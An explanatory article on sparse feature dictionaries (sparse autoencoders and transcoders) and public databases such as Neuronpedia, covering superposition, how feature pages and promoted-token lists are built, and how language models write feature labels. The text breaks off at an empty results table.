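# Sparse feature dictionaries and public feature databases as aids to reading the internals of language models

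## Neurons, features and circuits: the background

A sparse feature dictionary is a tool for reading the internal activity of a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text. A dictionary rewrites each list as a sum of a few "features", and many features respond to something a person can name, such as legal language or Hebrew text. Research groups have released dictionaries for several openly available models, and websites such as Neuronpedia give each feature its own page with example texts and a short label. Researchers who have traced a behaviour to certain parts of a model use these pages to find out what those parts stand for.

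This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) contrasts the field with behavioural testing, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs.

### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, the list has 512 entries; in large commercial models it has thousands. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the list h that it receives. Each computes an update of the same length and adds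 it:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because every step is an addition, the list at any layer equals the starting list plus everything the attention blocks and MLPs have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It lets them split the model's computation into separate contributions, if they set aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

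An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, or a single number in that list. The MLP multiplies the incoming list by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

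### Why single neurons are hard to read

The easiest model to read would have one neuron per concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "blue", which would have a high activation on the word and almost none elsewhere. Changing its activation would push the output towards or away from blue things. Some neurons come close to this. Many others fire (have a high activation) on things with no obvious connection, and researchers call these polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

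The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small artificial networks (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so if a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Overlap causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up part of the features that overlap with it. This interference can be tolerable if each feature is rare, since two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

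In an extreme case, a network stores two features in a single number. Suppose that number is a − b, where a and b are the features' strengths and neither is ever negative. If only the first feature is present, the number is positive and ReLU returns a. If only the second is present, the number is negative, and flipping its sign before applying ReLU returns b. The scheme fails only when both are present. Shi, Li and colleagues report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that such a readout becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. This is one reason the dictionaries below have a nonlinear step.

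Researchers still disagree about whether superposition makes neurons polysemantic in large language models. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic neurons appear even though the network has enough neurons for all its features. Shi and colleagues describe a simpler possible cause. Feature directions can be at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons, in which case each neuron responds to several features.

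In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, went further and argued that most of the evidence for arbitrary mixing had been misread. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning; in 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7% of that model's neurons. His preliminary figure for the newer Qwen3-32B is around 90%, but it counts the "poles" of neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already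 Clean'*.

The dispute affects how much researchers need a learned dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as dictionary features, and they trace circuits directly through neurons. Their finding does not make dictionaries useless, because a dictionary can recover readable features with or without superposition, provided that each activation is at least roughly a sum of a few directions.

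### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns such directions. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record its activations at one chosen place, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few active features. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is:

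f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

The first line is the encoder, which takes an activation x with n entries and computes M numbers, one per feature, where M is much larger than n. The function σ sets most of them to zero, and the rest are the strengths of the active features. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, then adds the results and a constant vector c to get the reconstruction x̂. The full set of M features is the feature dictionary for that place in the model.

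Early SAEs used ReLU for σ. With ReLU, too many features count as active, because a feature's input is often slightly above zero when the feature is absent. Lowering the constant b removes these false positives but also makes the measured strength of every feature that is present too small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets inputs below it to zero, leaving those above it unchanged. Another option, TopK, keeps only the K largest inputs.

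Training adjusts the matrices, constants and thresholds to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using many features, weighted by λ. S(f) can be the number of active features (the L0 penalty) or the sum of their strengths (the L1 penalty). L1 is easier to train with because a count gives the training procedure no slope to follow. However, L1 also causes the autoencoder to underestimate the strength of features that are present. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train on the count itself and estimate the missing slope.

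An example with two dimensions and three features shows the arithmetic. The activation is (3, 1), the encoder measures it along the features' own directions, and all the constants are zero.

| Feature | Direction | Input | Threshold | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 | 3 | 0 |

The third feature's input of 2.6 is below its threshold of 3, so it stays inactive. The decoder computes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and the reconstruction is exact. With plain ReLU, the third feature would have been active at 2.6, and the reconstruction would have been (4.56, 3.08).

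Training with an L0 penalty can favor an inexact reconstruction over an exact one. Using both features gives an error of 0 and a penalty of 2λ. Dropping the second feature gives the reconstruction (3, 0), with an error of 1 and a penalty of λ. If λ is greater than 1, the inexact reconstruction has the lower loss.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. An evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons scored the features as much easier to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

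### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the model, but not how an MLP turns the features before it into the features after it. The MLP contains thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the effect of one incoming feature depends on the rest of the activation.

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to imitate the MLP itself. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but x is now what the MLP receives, and the target is what the MLP puts out:

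loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

People who study circuits prefer the transcoder because, once trained, it can stand in for the MLP. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later feature's input is then the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a fixed number determined by the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder row. Effects that pass through attention need one more simplification, in which researchers hold the attention pattern and the rescaling step at their values on the given prompt.

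A cross-layer transcoder extends this to the whole stack. Each feature takes its input at one layer but can add to the imitated MLP output at that layer and at every later one. The imitated output of layer 3, for example, is a sum over the active features of layers 1, 2 and 3, with a separate decoder for each:

x̂(3) = D(1→3) f(1) + D(2→3) f(2) + D(3→3) f(3) + c(3)

With one ordinary transcoder per layer, information that persists through ten layers can show up as ten nearly identical features. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it once, which makes the resulting circuit shorter and easier to read. However, it requires many more decoder matrices, 78 instead of 12 for a model with 12 layers. The cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small in Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* has 589,824 features, 49,152 for each layer.

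### Circuits, ablation and steering

A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. The components can be as large as attention blocks and MLPs or as small as single features. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a skill across a dataset of questions. Others trace how features led to the answer on one prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph.

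Ablation means removing a component's contribution while the model runs and observing what is lost. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ablated a feature that fired on certain apostrophes. This lowered the logit of "s" more than that of any other token, as one would expect if the feature helps the model continue words like "let's".

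Steering means adding to a feature, or scaling it up or down, to see how the output changes. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains one way to do this for general readers, which is to encode the activation, change the strength of one feature, decode, and put the altered reconstruction back into the model. Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude is the most famous example. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) recounts that Anthropic added a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to the model's activation for every token, and the chatbot then worked the bridge into its response to any question.

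### A second model trained on the first

A language model contains neurons and attention blocks but no list of features. A feature dictionary is a second model trained on the language model's activations, and its contents depend on how it was trained.

Even the small example above has this problem. The activation (3, 1) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), but it also equals 2.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8). Both sums are exact and use two features, so their L0 penalties are equal. The L1 penalty is lower for the second sum, because its strengths add up to 3.5 instead of 4. We cannot tell from the activation alone whether the feature (0, 1) or the feature (0.6, 0.8) is "really" present.

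The choices include the size of the dictionary, the penalty and the random starting point. Barez and colleagues note that poor settings can make features duplicate or absorb one another, and that 10 to 50% of a badly tuned dictionary can be dead features, which almost never fire. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results. Good scores offer limited reassurance. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

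The other difficulty is reconstruction error. For a given training method and dictionary size, using fewer active features usually makes the reconstruction less faithful. When Cunningham and colleagues edited a model through its features to make it answer as it would for a different sentence, their sparser dictionaries left a larger gap that no number of edits closed. Circuit methods represent the unexplained part as unlabelled "error nodes". That part still affects the model's output, so a correct list of active features can omit something that the behaviour depends on.

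## What a public feature database stores and how to read a feature's page

A feature dictionary consists of matrices of numbers, and its features are unlabeled. To find out what a feature responds to, someone has to run the language model over a large amount of text and record where the feature is active. Public databases, of which Neuronpedia is the best known, publish these results for whole dictionaries so that readers don't have to repeat the work.

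### Neuronpedia and the dictionaries it hosts

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that the site was at one point a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of neurons and language models scored them. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin came to think the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024, with guidance from the SAE researcher Joseph Bloom, he closed it and began hosting data and tools for interpretability researchers. He made the code open source on 31 March 2025 so that research groups could run private copies with their own dictionaries. The public data then covered 11 models, with more than 60 million features and other directions, 50 million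 labels and 3 billion stored activations.

By November 2026 Neuronpedia listed more than 40 models and offered over five terabytes of data. It had also returned to its first subject, MLP neurons, and held 8.6 million of them along with 1.3 million community explanations. SAE features are now one part of the collection. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists tools for steering, drawing attribution graphs, browsing 36,000 attention heads, and translating activations directly into English.

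The main SAE collections on the site cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers the Gemma 2 models. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 and includes transcoders. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, is a set of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features. Alibaba has contributed Qwen Scope for its Qwen models. Closed models such as Claude have no feature pages on the site because outsiders cannot record their activations. Even open models have too many feature pages for people to check by hand. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and one dictionary of 16,384 features per layer makes 425,984 pages.

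Other viewers are smaller or more specialised. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a chat interface that ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's answer and let users turn them up or down. Before the release, Goodfire removed many features that it considered harmful, so a search could miss a feature that the dictionary contained. Goodfire has since deprecated the interface. Apollo Research publishes static pages that show a feature's activation on each token of an example text, along with the output tokens that the feature raises or lowers most. Google PAIR offers an explainer for general readers, who can hover over a feature to see the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers can generate pages for their own dictionaries with Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024), an open-source tool based on Anthropic's original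 viewer.

### One page, item by item

According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, every feature has an identifier made up of the model, the dictionary and an index number. In gemma-2-2b@20-gemmascope-res-16k:1566, for example, the middle part refers to a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for the residual stream at layer 20. The index is only a position in the dictionary, so this feature has no connection with feature 1567 in the same dictionary or feature 1566 in another.

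The configuration panel on the Neuronpedia page describes the dictionary and the run that produced the page. The dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 71 are active on an average token. The page draws its example texts from 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. The prompts come from an uncopyrighted version of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code and other writing.

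**Top activating texts** take up most of a typical page. To produce them, the operators run the model over the prompts, pass each activation through the dictionary's encoder, and keep the passages in which the feature reached its highest values. The page highlights the tokens on which the feature fired, and a reader can switch between a short snippet and the full prompt. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored examples for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small and found that they were 17-token windows, with only eight tokens on either side of the strongest activation. If a feature fires on the word "bank" only in articles about rivers, the snippets may be too short to show that condition.

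**Intermediate activations.** A feature's top examples are the passages where it is strongest, but it can also fire at half or a tenth of that strength. Some viewers also show these weaker activations, usually by dividing the range between zero and the highest activation into equal bands and drawing a few passages from each. The Stanford NLP Group's *Concept* pages group examples under headings such as "Subsample Interval 2". If the label is right, the lower bands should contain weaker or more doubtful instances of the same thing. If they contain something unrelated, the label describes only the feature's strongest activations.

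**Firing density** is the percentage of tokens on which the feature is active at all. For feature 1566 it is 0.053%, or about 2,500 of the 4.7 million tokens, so twenty top examples would cover less than 1% of the tokens where it fired. Density also gives a rough check on a feature's label. "Punctuation" would be an implausible label for this feature, since punctuation makes up far more than 0.053% of tokens.

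**Labels.** Feature 1566 has four, all from language models:

- references to the "Golden Gate" landmark in San Francisco
- references to the term "Golden," particularly in contexts related to awards and achievements
- "Golden" followed by sports teams or awards
- Golden + award/entity name

Each label appears above the name of the model that wrote it and a code for the method. The labels share the word "Golden" but differ in almost everything else. Someone who saw only the first label would conclude that the model has a feature for a bridge. Users can also vote on labels and add their own, and some labels have scores, but the label at the top of the page is not necessarily the best.

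**Similar features and neurons.** Pages can also list the features whose directions are closest to this one, and older pages compare the feature with single entries of the activation. On the Neuronpedia page for a "references to cities" feature in the first Gemma 2B, the largest entry of the feature's direction accounts for only 1.6% of the sum of the entries' absolute values. The feature is spread over many entries, so no single one could substitute for it.

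**Live test.** A reader can type any text and see how strongly the feature activates on each token. The server runs the language model on the new text and applies the encoder, as in the original run. For feature 1566, one test would be to compare "Golden Gate Bridge", "Golden Globe", "golden retriever" and "the bridge in San Francisco". If the first label were correct, the last phrase should activate the feature and the middle two should not.

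Users can also run live tests in bulk. Lin's *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (2025) describes a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with "z". Lin used the site's programming interface to test 427 such words from a Scrabble list, and the feature fired on every one. This is good evidence that the feature does not miss z-words. However, Lin reports no matching test on words that begin with other letters, so the result does not rule out a feature that fires on every rare word.

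### Promoted and suppressed tokens

The example texts show what makes a feature fire. Two further lists, headed "positive logits" and "negative logits", give the tokens that the feature most strongly pushes the model towards and away from through its direct effect on the output.

The calculation needs only two ingredients. One is the feature's decoder direction d. The other is the unembedding matrix U, which the model uses after its last layer to turn the residual stream into logits. U has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The list of scores is the product:

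scores = U d

Each token's score is the sum of the products of its row's entries with the entries of d. The page then shows the ten highest and the ten lowest. A made-up example with two dimensions and d = (0.6, 0.8) looks like this:

| Token | Row of U | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 | 1.4 |
| the | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 − 0.4 | −0.1 |
| wine | (−1, −0.5) | −0.6 − 0.4 | −1.0 |

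If the feature is active at strength 5, its direct contribution to "gate" is 7, before the model's final rescaling step.

For feature 1566, the promoted tokens include "ROD", "rod", " retriever" and the Arabic word for "gate", which complete "goldenrod", "golden retriever" and "Golden Gate". None of the four labels mentions plants or dogs. The simplest reading is that the feature represents the word "Golden" and helps the model predict what follows it. But the list also contains fragments of computer code and words in Basque and Latvian that have no obvious connection with gold, and one of these has the highest score, 0.85. The suppressed tokens, which start at −0.43, show no pattern.

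Other pages are easier to read. The Neuronpedia page for a Gemma 2 9B feature labeled "dashboard" lists ten promoted tokens, all forms or fragments of that word. This could mean that the feature helps the model write "dashboard" next, or only that it records that the current token is "dashboard". Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into lists of numbers at the start and to turn such lists into logits at the end, so a direction that stores the current token can score high on that token whether or not the model is about to repeat it.

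The product U d leaves out several things that affect what the feature really does:

- **Later layers.** Attention blocks and MLPs after the feature's layer can respond to it and write something quite different into the residual stream. After layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B there are five more layers, counting from zero as Neuronpedia does. After layer 5 there are twenty. A layer-5 feature with the label "names of U.S. states and cities" has a Neuronpedia page on which the promoted tokens are mostly punctuation marks and fragments. The label may still be right, because an early feature can work mainly by supplying information to later layers.
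- **Rescaling.** The final normalisation step divides by a quantity that depends on the whole activation, so the same feature strength changes the logits by different amounts in different texts.
- **The other candidates.** The product ranks the entire vocabulary, including tokens that the model would never choose in context. On the Neuronpedia page for the "references to cities" feature in the first Gemma 2B, the most suppressed token is the beginning-of-sequence marker, which has no place in the middle of a text.
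- **Whether the feature fires.** The calculation uses no text. One GPT-2 Small feature has a density of 0.000% and no known activations, yet its Neuronpedia page has a perfectly consistent list of promoted tokens, all of which begin with an opening bracket.

A promoted-token list is most useful for features near the end of a model and for checking a label that someone derived from example texts. If the list and the label disagree, the label may be wrong or the feature may act through later layers, and a reader cannot tell which from the page.

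### Finding a feature

Someone who has a feature's identifier, such as one from a circuit analysis, can go straight to its page by entering the model, the dictionary and the index. The site also has a button that opens a random feature. Looking at random features is a better way to judge a dictionary than browsing well-known ones, because people share links to features that are easy to interpret.

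Readers can also find features by searching their labels. Neuronpedia matches queries to labels by meaning, so a search for "sadness" can find a feature labelled "grief". Because the search covers only the labels, it will miss a relevant feature that a labelling model described badly, and it will return any unrelated feature whose label happens to fit. A search for "Golden Gate" could lead to feature 1566 because of only one of its four labels.

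The third way is to supply a text. The server runs the model on it, encodes the activations, and ranks the features that fire. By default, features with the highest activation on any token come first. The user can also select particular tokens and repeat the search, which ranks features by the sum of their activations on those tokens. In Neuronpedia's example, a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*, the first result after selecting the tokens of the title is a feature that fires on "Great". The user can also restrict the results to certain layers.

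In April 2025 Lin added a version that shows the top features for each token separately. By default it sorts features by the number of tokens on which they fired. For a passage about Magna Carta, the first result fired on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references. This version can search only one dictionary at a time. Users can hide features above a chosen density, as well as the beginning-of-sequence token, where activations can be so high that they obscure the others. The density filter removes features that fire on almost anything, but it can also remove general features that matter. Lin had to raise the limit to find a feature for all words beginning with "z", because it fires more often than a feature for "zebra".

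These rankings depend on what the user asks for. Sorting by highest activation favours features with large activations, which do not necessarily have a large effect on the output. Sorting by number of tokens favours broad features. Some dictionaries also lack text search. For example, on Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* page, users can find features in the EleutherAI release only by index, by label or at random.

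### Top examples come from one collection of text

A feature's top examples are the most extreme cases in one particular set of texts. A different set might have produced different examples and led the reader to a different conclusion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before SAEs came into use for language models. In each of several datasets, they found the sentences that most strongly activated a given unit of BERT, an early Google language model. The top sentences from one dataset often shared a clear theme, but those from another could share a different, equally clear theme for the same unit. A researcher using only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the theme they found there. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice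 of possible English sentences.

BERT is an old model, and the units studied in it were neurons and directions in activation space, not features of a sparse dictionary. Sparse features may well be less prone to the illusion, since training pushes each one to stay inactive on most text. But databases still choose examples the same way, by taking the top-ranked ones from a single corpus.

On Neuronpedia, the corpus that supplies a feature's example texts varies from one dictionary to another. Feature 1566 has examples from the Pile. The examples on a Llama Scope page come from SlimPajama, a different collection of web text, and those on a page for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B come from recorded conversations. Comparing example texts across dictionaries may therefore not show whether two features respond to the same thing.

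The mismatch is greatest when the examples on a chat model's feature pages come from ordinary web text, as with the "dashboard" feature above. Goodfire found that dictionaries trained on ordinary web text transferred less well to chat. Its researchers suspect that many features affecting a chatbot's behaviour fire on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which web text does not contain. Such a feature could be important in a conversation even if its page is empty or shows only weak and misleading examples.

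Prompt length also limits the examples. The prompts for feature 1566 have 128 tokens, so the examples on its page cannot show that it depends on something 500 tokens earlier. The live test can partly make up for both limits, because the reader can enter a longer text or a different kind of text.

### Stored values depend on how the model was run

A researcher who runs the same model and dictionary on a text from a feature's page should get activations that match the stored ones. Chen tried this with an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using the short snippets in Neuronpedia's database. The median feature's correlation between the new and stored activations was only 0.082. It rose to 0.978 when Chen placed a beginning-of-sequence token in front of each snippet.

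The cause is that transformers often produce extremely large values at the first position of a text, whatever token is there. If the text starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, that token takes these values and the real words are unaffected. Without that token, the large values fall on the first real word. In Chen's runs without the token, the first word's activation was 29.4 times the median for the other words, and the first word accounted for a median of 84% of all the feature activation in a snippet. The dictionary was trained on texts that began with the token, so it encoded an ordinary first word as if it were that token.

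The other positions were nearly unaffected. When Chen kept the faulty runs but ignored the first position, the median correlation was 0.985. Missing context probably explains most of the small remaining gap, since a snippet lacks the earlier words from the original run. On longer passages, where both runs used the same text, the correlation with the token in place was 0.999.

These figures come from one SAE on one small model, and other models may react less strongly to a missing token. But the same error could easily mislead someone looking up features for their own prompt. The features with the highest activations would fire on the first position of any text, and their pages would be unrelated to the prompt.

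Other settings can cause similar trouble. The page for feature 1566 lists the dictionary's architecture as JumpReLU but its activation function as ReLU. Anyone who rebuilt the encoder with plain ReLU would leave out the thresholds and find far too many active features. It is safer to load the released dictionary with its original code and compare a few activations with the stored values before relying on any page.

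## What a label says and how it is written

Search results and circuit diagrams often have room only for a feature's label, and a short label can be ambiguous. "Cities" could mean that the feature fires when a text mentions a city, or that it makes the model more likely to write a city's name next. It could also describe the feature's role in a longer computation, such as supplying a city to later layers that work out which country it is in.

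These claims need different evidence. Example texts can show what makes a feature fire. To learn how a feature affects the model's output, a researcher has to look at its promoted tokens or, better, steer the model with it and read the result. To establish the feature's role in a computation, they have to trace which earlier components activate it and which later ones it affects.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but pushes the model towards the concept of war. Either "business competition" or "war" would be an accurate but incomplete label. The feature seems to promote the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

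Labels based on example texts often differ from labels based on the tokens a feature promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for 100 Gemma Scope features and found them similar for only 41. For 23, the label based on promoted tokens was a more general version of the same idea. For another 23, the labels covered different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 13 they had no clear relation.

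Two features can also share a label but have different roles. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes two transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B that both respond to the word "all", one at layer 18 and one at layer 20. On the prompt "The team completed all", the layer-18 feature receives a contribution of 60.67 directly from the token's embedding and no more than 8.39 from any other source. The layer-20 feature receives 8.91 from the embedding and 8.03 from the layer-18 feature. The layer-18 feature detects the word, while the layer-20 feature partly relays that detection. A reader can't learn this difference from the label "all", which fits both features.

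### How a language model writes a label

Automated labelling began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 a set of passages on which a GPT-2 neuron fired strongly, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and asked it to describe the neuron briefly. OpenAI released labels for every neuron in GPT-2, but acknowledged in its announcement that most scored poorly and that GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

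Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then tested labels from this dataset in two ways. They checked whether the neuron fires on all the texts that fit the label and on no others, and whether the model uses the neuron to handle the concept. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts in their labels.

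Later pipelines follow the same basic procedure. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe one for SAE features:

1. They run the language model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, they select 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active.
3. They put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fired and list the strengths after each passage. In one sample passage the brackets enclose "over the moon", with strengths of 5, 6 and 9 for the three words.
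4. They send the passages to a labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B, and ask it to describe the common pattern briefly. The instructions tell it not to mention the brackets or list several possibilities. Worked examples show the kind of answer they want, such as "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".
5. The model must put its label on the last line after a fixed tag, so that a program can cut off everything else.

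The instructions cover only patterns in text, so a label from this pipeline describes what makes the feature fire, even if its wording suggests something about the output. The passages are also too short to show patterns that extend over more than 32 tokens, which Paulo and colleagues leave for future work.

The passages chosen in the second step strongly affect the label. Neuronpedia's older method, which follows Bills and colleagues, uses only the strongest examples. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues reproduced it, they gave the labelling model the top five, which for the "Golden" feature would be five of about 2,500 activations. Paulo and colleagues instead draw passages from the whole range of activation strengths.

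Showing the labelling model examples from a feature's whole range of activation strengths, rather than only the strongest, can make its label more accurate. From the strongest examples of one feature, the model concluded that the feature stood for the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the label based on them mentioned these words. Another model then used each label to sort passages in which the feature fired from passages in which it did not. It was right 74% of the time with the narrow label and 93% with the broad one.

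A wider sample can also hide the pattern. For another feature, the top examples produced a label about food, especially leftovers, with an accuracy of 89%. The wider sample produced a vague label about tokens near prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 54%, barely better than guessing. The wider sample gave better labels on average, but not for every feature.

The procedure has become cheap enough to run on whole dictionaries. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, estimated that running it on 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving seems to come from checking labels rather than writing them. At the prices of the time, a million labels would have cost $3,400 to write with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $96,000 to score with the same model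 using the older method. Paulo and colleagues later put the cost of writing a million labels with their own setup at $200.

### Features that help the model say something

Some features have example texts with nothing obvious in common. EleutherAI describes a feature at layer 4 of a Pythia model that fired mostly on function words and punctuation. The labelling model found no pattern in them. But the tokens the feature promoted included "her", "she", "herself" and "hers". Once the labelling model took these into account, it described the feature as being about pronouns for a female subject.

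A feature like this is hard to describe from its inputs. If it fires whenever the model predicts a female pronoun, an exact description of its inputs would have to cover everything that leads to that prediction. Its effect on the output is much simpler to describe. Paulo and colleagues make the same argument about a Gemma 2 9B feature that causes the model to write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the preceding text.

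Neuronpedia changed its labelling method in 2025 partly to deal with such cases. As Lin explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025), the site's older method looked mainly at the token on which a feature fired most strongly, but a feature that predicts "8" fires on whatever token comes before the 8. The new method, listed on the site as np_max-act-logits, also gives the labelling model the tokens that came immediately after the strongest activations and the tokens the feature promotes. If the tokens that came after show a pattern, the model must answer with "say" followed by the pattern. The instructions also forbid padding such as "tokens related to the word", and a program tidies up the answer.

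Lin gives these examples from the Gemma 2 2B transcoders:

| Feature | Older label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| 20-gemmascope-transcoder-16k:14110 | "citation numbers" | "say 8" |
| 21-gemmascope-transcoder-16k:5943 | a mix of locations, political words and code | "cities" |
| 21-gemmascope-transcoder-16k:11060 | a 23-word description | "sounds" |

With the older method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet could label feature 14110 only as "citation numbers". The following tokens, all 8s, made a more precise label possible. For feature 5943, the promoted tokens were enough because they were all cities.

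"Say 8" is a better label than "citation numbers", but the evidence for it is weaker than the wording suggests. An 8 followed the feature's strongest activations in the recorded texts, but the model had not written those texts. Lin also notes that the feature's promoted tokens were unrelated to the number 8. The feature may still lead the model to write 8 by acting through later layers, but someone would have to steer or ablate it to find out. Conversely, the label "cities" came from promoted tokens, so it describes the output, but without the word "say" most readers would take it to mean that the feature fires on cities.

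Lin concedes that the new method may do worse on subtle patterns in longer texts, because it is designed to produce very short answers and often uses lists of tokens without their full context. He had not found an example of this when he wrote. He had run the method on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders, and the site shows the results by default in its attribution graphs. A graph that also included earlier layers would contain labels from different methods, so it helps to check the method code on the feature page before comparing two labels.

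### Labels from output effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried labelling features without any example texts. In their simpler method, they give GPT-4o mini the 50 tokens a feature most promotes and the 50 it most suppresses, and ask what they have in common. In the other, they run the language model on 32 random passages with the feature held at a high strength, and record which tokens' logits change most on average. Because this runs the rest of the model, it also captures effects that pass through later layers.

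Both methods take far less computation than searching for example texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the MLP features of Gemma 2 2B, a search on the scale of Neuronpedia's takes about 140 times as much computation as the promoted-token method and nearly 400 times as much as the steering method.

They checked the labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five that did not, and the label passed if the feature fired more strongly on the fitting ones. In the output test, a judge saw text that the model had written with the feature turned up, alongside text written with each of two other features turned up, and had to pick the text that matched the label. A random guess would pass a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed for two groups of SAE features, with margins of error of two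 to three points.

| Evidence for the label | GPT-2 Small residual stream, input test | Same, output test | Llama 3.1 8B MLP, input test | Same, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
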